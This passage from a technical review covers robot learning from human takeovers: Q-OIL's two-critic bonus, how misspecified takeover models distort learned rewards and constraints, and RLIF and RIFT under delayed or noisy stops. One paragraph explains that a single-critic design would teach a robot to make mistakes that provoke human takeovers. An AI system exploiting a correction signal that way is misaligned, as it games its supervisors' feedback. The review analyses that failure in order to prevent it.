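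Some corrections also followed a different plan from the arm's. A person might grasp an object from the left while the arm was learning to grasp it from the right, and copying both could teach the arm a confused mixture of the two. Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. The engineer supplies the task reward, and Q-OIL adds a small bonus for every step under human control.

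The method trains two critics, which differ only in the bonus:

task critic's target = task reward + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here *a*′ is the action the current policy would take next. The policy learns to choose actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values, and a weak copying term also trains it to imitate the corrections.

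Both targets use the task critic to estimate future reward, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. With the bonus of 0.025 per step used in the main experiments, a correction lasting 50 steps earns a discounted total of 0.99, almost as much as completing the task. A single critic would credit this total to the mistake that caused the takeover, so the robot would learn to make mistakes that lead to takeovers. In simulations with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew, while the version with two critics remained stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

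As takeovers become rarer, corrections make up a smaller share of the training data, and the researchers argue that the bonus's influence fades to zero. This is true on average, but a correction that the robot never repeats on its own keeps its full bonus. If the task critic is accurate, a bonus of 0.025 can only change the choice between actions whose values differ by less than 0.025, equivalent to about two and a half wasted steps near the goal.

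Q-OIL did best of the six algorithms when the four people supervised simulated arms. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. They also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained policies for a two-armed robot. The table compares Q-OIL with a method that combines task reward and copying in the same way but has no bonus.

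| Task and measure | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket, success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success | 30% | 70% |
| Same task, steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

This is the most informative comparison, because both methods received the same kind of reward and corrections. The success rates come from 30 test runs for the bottle and only 10 for the coffee beans, so the difference for the coffee beans is four runs. When the simulated supervisors gave perfect corrections, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive, as expected if Q-OIL's strength is coping with poor corrections.

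During training, Q-OIL uses the progress-based model only to simulate a supervisor. It gives every correction the same bonus whatever led to the takeover, so the bonus does not depend on why the person acted. However, someone must define the goal separately. In the pen-in-bowl task, for instance, a trained classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects the pen in the bowl. If a similar detector rewarded the arm for delivering the glass, the careful pass and the close one would both earn 1, and discounting would favour the faster one. The supervisor's corrections might lead the arm to try the wider path, but the task reward would not include her objection to passing close to the shelf.

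## How a wrong takeover model distorts a learned reward

People in the recorded sessions took over for reasons that no simple takeover model fully captures. A learner that infers a reward from takeovers will therefore nearly always be misspecified, meaning that the takeover model it assumes differs from how the supervisor decides. Some mismatches are harmless, but others make the agent choose the wrong action no matter how much data it collects.

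### A wrong tolerance or noise width

In the glass example, the supervisor has a tolerance of 3.5 and a noise width of 2. A learner that uses the probit model with other numbers to turn her takeover rates back into value gaps gets

inferred gap = assumed tolerance + (assumed noise/true noise) · (true gap − true tolerance)

The table shows two such errors, one at a time.

| Option | True gap | Inferred gap if tolerance is taken as 1.5 | Inferred gap if noise is taken as 4 |
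|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful pass | 0 | −2 | −3.5 |
| B, careful but slow pass | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C, fast and close pass | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| D, hits the shelf | 8 | 6 | 12.5 |
| E, stays put | 10 | 8 | 16.5 |

The wrong tolerance lowers every inferred gap by 2, and the wrong noise width doubles the differences between options. Neither error changes the ranking, so the arm still chooses A, or the best remaining option if someone blocks A. The negative gaps are also a sign of error, because no option can be better than the best one. If the learner subtracts A's inferred gap from all five, the first error disappears, but the gaps are still twice their true size because of the second.

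Without that subtraction, a wrong tolerance can change the best policy in longer tasks. If the learner uses the negative of each inferred gap as the reward for that step, a tolerance that is 2 too low adds 2 points to every step. Suppose the arm can finish the job in either one perfect step or two steps with a gap of 0.5 each. Ignoring discounting, the true totals are 0 and −1. The extra points change them to 2 and 3, so the arm takes the longer route.

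The doubled differences matter when someone adds a reward from another source. If a customer offers 6 points for the fast pass, C is worth 12 points, more than A. An arm whose learned reward puts C 8 points below A will still choose A.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the Boltzmann rule, a wrong noise parameter β doesn't change how the learned reward ranks policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong noise level as a rescaling of the reward, and finds that an agent using the learned reward then performs about as well as the expert in new environments.

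*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports that a learner that inverts choice probabilities with the wrong curve still makes an error even when it knows those probabilities exactly. For takeovers, any rising curve gives the right order of actions within one state, but the arm can still rank sequences of steps wrongly. Suppose one route has a single mistake with a gap of 8 and then a perfect step, while another has two mistakes with a gap of 4.2 each. The first loses 8 points and the second 8.4. A learner that replaces the probit curve with a logistic one of the same midpoint and steepness estimates the losses at 8.5 and 8.4, so it picks the second route, which is worse.

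### When tolerance varies from place to place

Suppose one way past the shelf crosses a new rug, and the supervisor is nervous about spills there. Her tolerance is 0.5 over the rug and 3.5 everywhere else. A pass over the rug with a gap of 1 has a takeover rate of

F((1 − 0.5)/2) = F(0.25) = 0.599

A learner that assumes a tolerance of 3.5 everywhere infers a gap of 4 from this, so it treats crossing the rug as being as bad as the fast, close pass. Even a perfect pass over the rug would have a takeover rate of 0.401, from which the learner would infer a gap of 3, because it mistakes the supervisor's caution for evidence of harm.

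This error can change the best policy. If the only alternative to the rug is a detour with a gap of 2, the arm should cross the rug, but it will take the detour because 2 is less than 4.

Varying noise can have the opposite effect and make an action look less harmful than it is. If the supervisor's noise width rises to 4 in a badly lit corner, an action there with a gap of 8 has a takeover rate of 0.870. A learner that assumes a width of 2 infers a gap of 5.75, and would prefer this action to one in good light with a gap of 6.

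If a varying tolerance is the same for every action in a state, subtracting the smallest inferred gap in that state removes the error, provided the arm has tried the best action there. But the rug affects only some of the actions available at the start, so the error differs between those actions and the subtraction can't remove it.

### When the supervisor expects something else

In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the supervisor decides before she sees the robot's next action. Suppose she would choose A herself but thinks the arm is equally likely to do A or D. She expects an average value of (10 + 2)/2 = 6, which is 4 below A, so she takes over at a rate of 0.599 even though the arm was about to do A.

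If the learner assumes the supervisor took over because of what the arm was really going to do, it gives A a gap of 4. She may still predict B correctly, perhaps because a slow start is easy to recognise, and B then keeps its gap of 1. In that case the arm learns to prefer B, the slow pass, and loses a point on every run. If she instead expects the same mixture of A and D before every option, all five takeover rates are 0.599, and the takeovers contain no information about which option is best.

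*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes assigning a person's feedback to the behaviour they expected instead of the actual behaviour. In this example, that gives the right answer. The average gap of A and D must be 4, and A's gap is 0, so D's gap is 8, and the arm would have learned how bad a collision is without causing one. But the learner must know what the person expected, and the paper acknowledges that precise models of people's beliefs are unrealistic.

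### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

The examples so far involve fairly large mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a slightly wrong model of a person demonstrating a task always leads to a slightly wrong reward. Their learner chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under its model of the person. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

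Their first theorem is a worst-case result for continuous actions, such as joystick movements. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but whose true parameters are far from the learned ones. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

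Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high numbers if its parameter is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The person picks 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. The parameter is actually near 0, but the person enormously overrates a very narrow range of numbers around 1. Because the range is so narrow, the person's probabilities as a whole hardly differ from the model's. They call the example adversarial because the bias affects exactly the recorded actions, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

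The error can be arbitrarily large, as they describe it, only if the range of parameters is unlimited. The theorem's lower bound on the squared error, half the squared width of that range, is also slightly too high. If the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the learner estimates 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, so the argument supports a bound of only a quarter of the squared width.

Their second theorem is more encouraging:

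average squared error ≤ (2/c) · (KL divergence at the true reward)

Its two main conditions are that a single reward fits the data best and that the action probabilities are strongly log-concave, both for the person and for the model. Strongly log-concave means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least *c*.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well the learned and true rewards fit the data under the assumed model. The learned reward fits at least as well as the true one, but its advantage can't exceed the KL divergence at the true reward, because nothing fits the data better than the person's own probabilities. If the two rewards are a distance *d* apart, the curvature makes that advantage at least (c/2) · d², so (c/2) · d² is at most the divergence. This version of the argument needs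 the curvature only in the assumed model, where an engineer can check it.

Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the assumed human model affects the inferred reward, using three grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. Their simulated people underestimated how often a move would go astray, cared too little about later rewards or were still learning the controls. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate 10 real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to this policy. In each test, though, the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Errors can be harder to spot in a reward with many unknown parts.

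### Why another analysis is more pessimistic

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study methods that infer a reward from behaviour. They conclude that even very mild misspecification of the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure error by comparing how two rewards rank policies, on a scale where 0 means the same order, 1 the opposite order and about 0.5 no particular relation. A model passes their test only if it keeps the error below a chosen limit for every reward under consideration.

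One of their theorems covers any model in which a small change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly. If the candidate rewards include every reward of some fixed size, no such model can guarantee an error below 1 when the observed behaviour differs even slightly from the model's predictions. To see why, suppose the arm has only options A and B. One reward puts A ahead by 0.01, and another puts B ahead by 0.01. Under either reward, with the usual tolerance and noise, the takeover rates are 0.0401 for the better option and 0.0405 for the worse one, so a tiny disturbance could swap the two rates.

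Skalse and Abate's measure treats the swap as a complete reversal, even though choosing wrongly loses only 0.01 and an engineer might not care. The measure ignores the size of rewards because they have no natural unit. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as required without strengthening the preference between A and B.

They also show that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. This applies to models in which potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose the arm can go straight past the shelf or stop at the sink first. Compared with the true reward, another reward pays 99 points more for going to the sink and 100 less for leaving it. If the supervisor uses a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel:

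99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0

She therefore takes over in the same situations under both rewards. But to a learner that assumes 0.95, the detour is worth 99 − 95 = 4 points more under the second reward than under the first. If the payments were ten times as large, the difference would be 40 points.

A similar theorem applies to any error about where actions lead, if behaviour depends only on average rewards. Suppose the supervisor thinks a quick pass clears the shelf eight times in ten and knocks it otherwise, but it really clears it nine times in ten. If the reward is 1 for clearing the shelf and −9 for a knock, she expects an average of −1. She expects the same average if the reward is −11 for clearing it and 39 for a knock. Her takeovers are therefore identical under both rewards, but the real averages are 0 and −6.

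The two papers disagree in large part because they allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and outcomes allow every possible reward, including ones a sensible engineer would rule out, such as a reward of 39 for hitting a shelf. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one fits best, which excludes the alternatives that cause the trouble. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit equally well in most real cases. They also criticise the use of parameter distance, because two rewards can have almost the same parameters but rank policies in opposite orders, or have very different parameters but rank them identically.

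The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest, because a linear bound can still be enormous. Hong and colleagues limit the effect of a wrong discount factor on the KL divergence to

2 · (number of actions) · R_max · (difference in discount factors)/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where R_max is again the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this limit is 800, and the error in the reward may be 2/c times as large again. The bound is linear, but it would not reassure anyone who had to rely on it. Their experiments are better evidence that ordinary biases do limited damage, at least when little about the reward is unknown.

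### Which conditions takeovers meet

Both papers concern people who perform a task, but the arguments also apply to the decision to take over if we treat it as the person's action. The next table compares the two takeover models with the conditions.

| Condition | Result that needs it | Does a takeover model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions | Large errors from small biases (Hong and colleagues) | Not for timing, which is a yes-or-no decision; usually for corrections |
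| One reward fits best | Linear bound (Hong and colleagues) | Only if the engineer restricts the candidate rewards |
| Strong log-concavity | Linear bound (Hong and colleagues) | Noisy-rational model: for a limited range of gaps; threshold model: no |
| Small changes in reward barely change behaviour | Sensitivity to small disturbances (Skalse and Abate) | Noisy-rational model: yes; threshold model: no |
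| Potential shaping doesn't change behaviour | Sensitivity to the discount factor (Skalse and Abate) | Yes if she judges value gaps; no if she uses a fixed bar |
| Only average rewards matter | Sensitivity to where actions lead (Skalse and Abate) | Yes if she judges by averages |

The first row is encouraging for timing. A takeover either happens or doesn't, so there is no small set of actions where a large bias could go unnoticed.

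Strong log-concavity is harder to satisfy. If the learner knows the tolerance and noise width and only has to estimate the gap of a single option, the probit model gives a *c* of about 0.04 for gaps between 0 and 6. The multiplier 2/c is then about 48. If gaps can reach 10, the multiplier rises to about 1,200, because takeover rates are a poor measure of gaps so far above the supervisor's tolerance.

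The condition can also fail when the gap comes from planning. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is best if the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. The condition fails when an action becomes less attractive as the parameter rises and then more attractive again.

One of Skalse and Abate's theorems does not apply to the threshold model because its predictions are discontinuous, but the learner can still choose a bad reward even if the model is correct. Skalse and Abate find the same defect in the assumption that people always act optimally. The linear bound doesn't help with a sharp threshold either, because the KL divergence is infinite if the supervisor takes over even once where the model rules it out.

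### Assuming the wrong kind of supervisor

A supervisor may behave in ways that the noisy-rational model can't describe with any choice of tolerance and noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan measured what happens when a learner assumes Boltzmann choice but the person has some other bias. Their simulated people included optimists, people who overestimated their control over chance events, people who felt losses more strongly than gains, and several kinds of short-sighted planners.

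The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. The researchers scored the learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward after seeing the behaviour. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the data scores ln 64 = 4.16. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of only 0.001 scores 6.9, which is worse than ignoring the data.

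Learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice did much worse than learners with the right model, and sometimes worse than the starting guess. In one maze, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was beyond her planning range. The Boltzmann learner inferred from this that the larger reward wasn't worth much more.

A learner given the right kind of bias but not its strength often did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Assuming short-sightedness helped with short-sighted people even when the assumed form was wrong. A learner that assumed a low discount factor did fairly well with a person who looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, and vice versa.

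All of these people were simulated, and they demonstrated tasks instead of supervising them. The results still suggest that an engineer should worry more about the form of the takeover model than about the exact value of its tolerance. If people take over when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded, a model based on the current value gap has the wrong form, whatever its parameters.

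### Fitting the tolerance together with the reward

An engineer who doesn't know the supervisor's tolerance can let the learner estimate it along with the gaps. In the glass example, the six unknowns are then the tolerance, the noise width and the gaps of B, C, D and E. Takeover rates don't fix a unit, so the learner can find only five ratios between them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless one with a lot at stake.

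Five ratios can fit any five takeover rates perfectly, so data from one state can't test the model. A second state with five options adds five rates but only four unknown gaps, if the tolerance and noise width are the same in both. The extra rate lets the learner check whether the best option triggers takeovers equally often in both states, at a rate of 0.040. If the best option tried in one state has a rate of 0.401, the check fails, but the learner can't tell whether the supervisor is nervous there or the arm hasn't yet tried a good action.

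A learner can also fit different parameters for different conditions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits separate noise parameters, but one shared reward, to demonstrations people gave freely and demonstrations they gave after being told what to attend to. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β for each answer according to how reliable that answer is likely to be. To apply either approach to takeovers, a learner needs independent evidence of when the supervisor is nervous or distracted. Without it, the tolerance can vary freely, and any set of gaps can fit the log.

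More general work on reward learning has found similar problems. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if a learner favours the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model, learning both together from one stream of data always allows degenerate solutions. Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. More data of the same kind would not rule out the degenerate solutions, because they fit that data too.

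### Anchoring with known actions

Suppose the engineer knows that one pass over the rug is the best available. The supervisor stops it at a rate of 0.401, and F⁻¹(0.401) is −0.25. With a noise width of 2, her tolerance over the rug must be 0.5. The pass that looked as bad as a gap of 4 then gets its correct gap of 1. With a second action whose gap is known, the engineer could also work out the noise width from how much F⁻¹ of the takeover rate changes for a known difference in gap.

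An anchor can also reveal a wrong assumption about what the supervisor expects. Suppose she stops the careful pass A at a rate of 0.599 because she fears a collision, and the engineer knows that A is best. The formula then gives a tolerance of −0.5. A negative tolerance would mean that she takes over even when she has nothing to gain, so the engineer should ask what she thought the arm was going to do.

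This method can't detect a bad anchor. If the engineer believes a pass is perfect but its true gap is 1, every gap the learner infers in that place will be 1 too low. The method also assumes that she watches the anchor as closely as she watches everything else. She may relax during a familiar movement and tense up during a new one, and the arm would then underrate new movements.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses whole tasks with known rewards instead of single anchors. It trains a model to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a formula for how people decide. The model could capture habits that no engineer thought to include, but only if the training tasks bring out the same habits as the real job.

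Several supervisors can also serve as checks on each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several demonstrators, each with a stated degree of imperfection, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all of them. If three supervisors of the arm had sharp tolerances of 0.5, 3.5 and 5, together they would show that B's gap is between 0.5 and 3.5, C's is between 3.5 and 5, and those of D and E are above 5. One supervisor alone could not show that B falls between A and C.

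If the engineer records the most lenient supervisor's tolerance as 3, C's gap has to be both below 3 and above 3.5, and the contradiction reveals the mistake. But if the engineer records the middle supervisor's tolerance as 4.5, C's gap appears to lie between 4.5 and 5. This range excludes the true value of 4, but there is no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

### Checking against takeovers the learner hasn't seen

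A common test is to set some takeovers aside and check whether the fitted model predicts them. This can show that the curve is wrong, or that the supervisor's takeovers depend on something missing from the model, unless changes in the fitted gaps can compensate for the mistake.

In the rug example, the learner's model has a gap of 4 and a tolerance of 3.5, and it predicts a takeover rate of 0.599 for the pass with a gap of 1. New runs with the same supervisor will match this prediction exactly, although the arm still takes the wrong route. The same is true if the supervisor keeps expecting a collision before a careful pass.

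The test is more useful if the unseen takeovers come from different conditions. A second supervisor who isn't nervous about the rug would stop that pass at a rate of 0.106, far below the predicted 0.599. But if everyone in the house is nervous about the rug, their takeovers will all fit the wrong reward. The engineer would then need evidence from outside the log, such as a count of how often passes over the rug end in a spill.

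## How a wrong takeover model distorts a learned constraint or a takeover-avoiding policy

A wrong takeover model can change how heavily an inferred reward penalises an action. A safety constraint only separates permitted behaviour from forbidden behaviour, so a wrong model makes it forbid something harmless or permit something dangerous.

### Late takeovers

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a ledge at 0.5 metres per second. The supervisor decides to stop it when it is 1 metre away, but needs 0.8 seconds to press the button. By then the robot has moved another 0.4 metres, so the log puts the takeover at 0.6 metres. A learner that treats this point as the edge of the safe region draws the boundary 0.4 metres too close to the ledge. In general,

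recorded distance = intended distance − speed × delay

At 0.25 metres per second, the log would record the takeover at 0.8 metres, so the size of the error depends on the robot's speed.

A delay of 0.8 seconds is realistic. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied company reports on self-driving car tests in California. After the car signalled a system failure, test drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz, with standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.90 seconds. These times are measured from the car's alarm, so a supervisor who has to notice the danger herself will probably be slower. Reaction times also rose with the distance driven, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. If the robot's supervisor slowed from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in the same way, the boundary at a speed of 0.5 metres per second would move from 0.6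 to 0.4 metres, even if she still had the same safe distance in mind.

Recording more takeovers averages out the variation in her reaction time, but doesn't remove the mean delay. Takeovers at different speeds can help the engineer estimate that delay. In the example, the recorded distance falls by 0.2 metres when the speed rises by 0.25 metres per second, which gives a delay of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 seconds and an intended distance of 1 metre. But this only works if she wants the same distance at every speed. If she instead decides to act when the robot is 2 seconds from the ledge, the recorded takeovers are at 0.6 and 0.3 metres, both 1.2 seconds from the ledge. The engineer then can't tell whether she wanted 2 seconds and was 0.8 seconds late, or wanted 1.5 seconds and was 0.3 seconds late.

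The error may go unnoticed until the robot changes. If the robot brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop from its higher speed, so even the wrong boundary leaves 10 centimetres to spare. With a heavy load, it might brake at only 0.15 and need 0.83 metres. It would then go over the ledge if it began to brake at the learned boundary, but not if it began at the supervisor's intended one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraints learned from safe demonstrations also depend on the robot, because the methods recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, and that set depends on how the robot in the data could move.

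Expert Intervention Learning labels a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad, which partly allows for delay, but the number has to match the supervisor's delay. At ten steps per second, a window of 15 steps covers 0.75 metres at the higher speed and would put the boundary 1.35 metres from the ledge, 0.35 metres too far. A longer window allows for later takeovers but also labels more harmless steps as bad.

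*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* handles late takeovers by asking the supervisor afterwards roughly how late she was. The method uses her answer to estimate her limit at the time, meaning how much accumulated error she was letting pass, and then compares stretches of behaviour. If she stopped one stretch when her limit was 5 and left another alone when it was 3, the first must have accumulated more than 5 and the second at most 3, so the first was worse. With the limits swapped, the method draws no conclusion, because the stretch she left alone might have accumulated more error. In simulated tests, including driving, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delay. It relies on people knowing in hindsight how late they were, which seems plausible for a distracted moment but less so for a danger they never noticed.

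The choice of timestamp can add to the delay. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), drivers start to intervene before the assistance system disengages in almost two thirds of takeovers that involve braking or steering. If an engineer logs only the disengagement, many drivers will appear to have reacted later than they did. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, when the human was already in control. A learner that treats every step under human control as safe could therefore mislabel some of the most dangerous moments.

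### Impatience and missed dangers

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take over when progress is slow. Suppose a robot sometimes hesitates in a doorway, where it is in no danger, and the supervisor takes over in 60 per cent of the runs in which it hesitates. A learner that treats takeovers as signs of danger, and forbids whatever the supervisor stops more than half the time, will forbid the doorway, which may leave the robot with no way into the room.

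When the supervisor misses a danger, the learned constraint omits it. For example, if a pillar hides a wet patch from her, she never stops the robot there, and the learner marks the patch as safe.

More data can remove some of these errors:

| Source of error | Effect on the constraint | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time varies from run to run | Blurred boundary | Yes |
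| Reaction time is long on average | Boundary too close to the danger | No |
| She sometimes stops the robot by accident | Harmless acts may look dangerous | Yes, if the learner allows for accidents |
| She is impatient in one kind of situation | Harmless acts forbidden | No |
| She sometimes overlooks a danger | Possible hole | Yes, if the learner allows for oversights |
| She can't see or recognise a danger | Hole | No |

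Suppose a supervisor accidentally stops the robot in 5 per cent of its runs through a harmless place. A learner that goes by what she does in the majority of runs has a 5 per cent chance of forbidding the place after one run, but less than a one in 100,000 chance after 11. A learner that forbids any place where she has ever stopped the robot gets worse with more data, because after 100 runs there is a 99 per cent chance that she has stopped it there at least once. A learner that permits any place where she has ever let the robot pass makes the opposite error. If she overlooks a danger in 30 per cent of runs, there is a 97 per cent chance that this learner will permit the dangerous place after ten runs.

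A wrong ban can also be harder to correct than a missing one. If the robot obeys the constraint while it is still learning, it stops using the doorway, so no later run can show that the doorway was harmless. It keeps driving over the wet patch, where the ban is missing, so someone may notice the danger, but each run also risks an accident.

An engineer can separate the motives for takeovers by checking what would have happened without them. The Californian test drivers had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary, whether for comfort, for safety or because other road users behaved erratically. Google reported only the takeovers that safety required, and simulated what would have happened without them. Dixit and colleagues write that 13 of the 69 reported takeovers prevented a collision, according to the simulations. Google judged the other 56 safety-critical for reasons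 such as traffic lights, traffic laws or failing to give way to pedestrians. A learner that counted only simulated collisions as danger would have discarded those 56, so this check still requires someone to define danger.

A supervisor's willingness to take over may also depend on what the machine did earlier. In the Californian data, drivers chose to take over more often in months when the cars gave up control on their own more often (correlation 0.73). Dixit and colleagues think the failures reduced drivers' trust. But only two companies reported both kinds of event, and their overall rates were about 1.1 and 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, so differences between the companies could explain part of the correlation. If trust is the reason, a constraint learned after a series of failures will be stricter than one learned in a month with few failures, even on the same roads.

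### When the learner is wrong about the supervisor's options

Takeovers can also mislead a learner that understands the supervisor's motives but not what else she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that interpret a choice by comparing it with a list of alternatives, as in the method of Jeon and colleagues. It classifies the possible mistakes by how the learner's list differs from the person's real options, and by whether the best option on either list was available to them.

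| Class | Learner's list | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

Regret is the true reward a learner loses compared with one that has the right list, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help. The figures come from 24 cases per class in grid worlds with patches of lava, where a simulated person demonstrated the best path on her list.

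Class B3 is the worst because the person's choice can be the worst item on the learner's list. The learner then infers the opposite of what she wants. However, the median regret was 0 in every class, and B3's high average came from a few extreme cases, the largest with a regret of 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that A1 and A2 mistakes cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur with the two lists swapped. This result doesn't protect an engineer who always makes the same kind of mistake.

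The ledge example shows how a takeover could lead to a B3 mistake. Suppose the robot is about to fall and the supervisor has only a stop button. She can stop the robot, which is worth 0, or let it fall, which is worth −2. The engineer wrongly believes that the robot would have passed the ledge safely, which is worth 1, and that the supervisor could have steered it along a better route, which is worth 2. At first, the learner considers two rewards equally likely, the true one and one with all the signs reversed. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a single stop changes the learner's beliefs as follows.

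| Options on the learner's list | Probability of the true reward | Probability of the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, fall (correct) | 88% | 12% |
| Stop, safe pass, better route (B3) | 12% | 88% |
| All four (B2) | 44% | 56% |

With the B3 list, the learner infers that she prefers standing still to two good ways of doing the job. A constraint learner could make a similar mistake and forbid both of those ways.

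Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, since this makes B3 mistakes less likely. In the example, adding the fall to the list makes the error much smaller, but the learner still favours the reversed reward and would give it a probability of 91 per cent after ten such stops. A long list therefore doesn't remove the need to find out which controls the supervisor had and what she thought the robot was about to do. The experiments used demonstrations and mostly random lists, so they don't show how often B3 mistakes would occur with real takeovers.

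### What takeover avoidance still assumes

RLIF can be misspecified even though it doesn't need a list of options or a formula for the supervisor's decisions. It subtracts a point for the step before each takeover, which makes sense only if that step, or something that led to it, caused the takeover. It also treats fewer takeovers as better performance.

Takeovers can become rarer even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in 20 per cent of its runs and the supervisor takes over every time. If she later comes to trust the robot and takes over in only half of those runs, the takeover rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, just as it would if the robot had halved its mistakes. To tell these two cases apart, an engineer needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the supervisor. In their simulations, Pronovost and colleagues tested the trained policies on the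 task without any takeovers, which gave them such a measure.

### Delayed stops

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF and RIFT, which also penalises departures from the prior policy, in a simulated spacecraft landing where the supervisor stopped the agent late. She pressed the stop button a fixed number of steps after the agent's action crossed her threshold. If the run ended before then, she pressed it on the last step. The table gives success rates with 95 per cent confidence margins.

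| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 ± 16% | 99% |
| 4 | 46 ± 21% | 99% |
| 8 | 27 ± 25% | 100% |
| 16 | 39 ± 20% | 99% |
| 32 | 1 ± 2% | 99% |
| 64 | 2 ± 3% | 99 ± 1% |

The margins for RLIF are too wide to rank the shorter delays, but its sharp drop in performance at 32 steps is clear. Pronovost and colleagues explain that delay makes it hard to work out which action deserved the penalty. For example, the craft may descend too fast, slow down and be hovering safely when the stop arrives. The penalty then falls on hovering, which did no harm. If a quarter of the visits to that state follow a fast descent, hovering there receives an average penalty of 0.25 points.

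The rule for runs that end early may have made this worse. With a long delay, more of the penalties fall on the last step, which in a successful run is the landing.

RIFT's impressive result shows that late stops didn't spoil the policy. But its success rate was already 99 per cent without delay, and the comparison lists no result for the prior policy alone, so the result doesn't show how much RIFT still learned from late stops.

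### False and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues also added random errors to the supervisor's decisions. They measured false stops as the probability of at least one in a successful run of typical length, and missed stops as the probability that the supervisor failed to stop at any given step that called for a stop.

| Error probability | RLIF, false stops | RIFT, false stops | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops |
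|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 95% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 91% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.98 | 43% | 78% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

RIFT still works well when the supervisor misses stops, because missed stops shrink the average penalty without changing which actions receive it. If the supervisor misses 99 per cent of unacceptable steps, the average penalty for such a step falls from 1 point to 0.01. This has the same effect as making RIFT's weight on the prior policy 100 times as large, and the weight in these experiments was only 0.001. Even then, an agent that behaves unacceptably for 100 steps in a row has a 63 per cent chance of being stopped at least once.

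False stops do more damage because they end runs that were going well. At the highest noise level, only about one good run in ten gets halfway and one in 100 reaches the ground, so the agent rarely sees a landing. RIFT and RLIF show no clear difference at that level, with success rates of 61 and 59 per cent and margins of 17 and 24 points, although Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT still improves significantly on RLIF under extreme noise of this kind.

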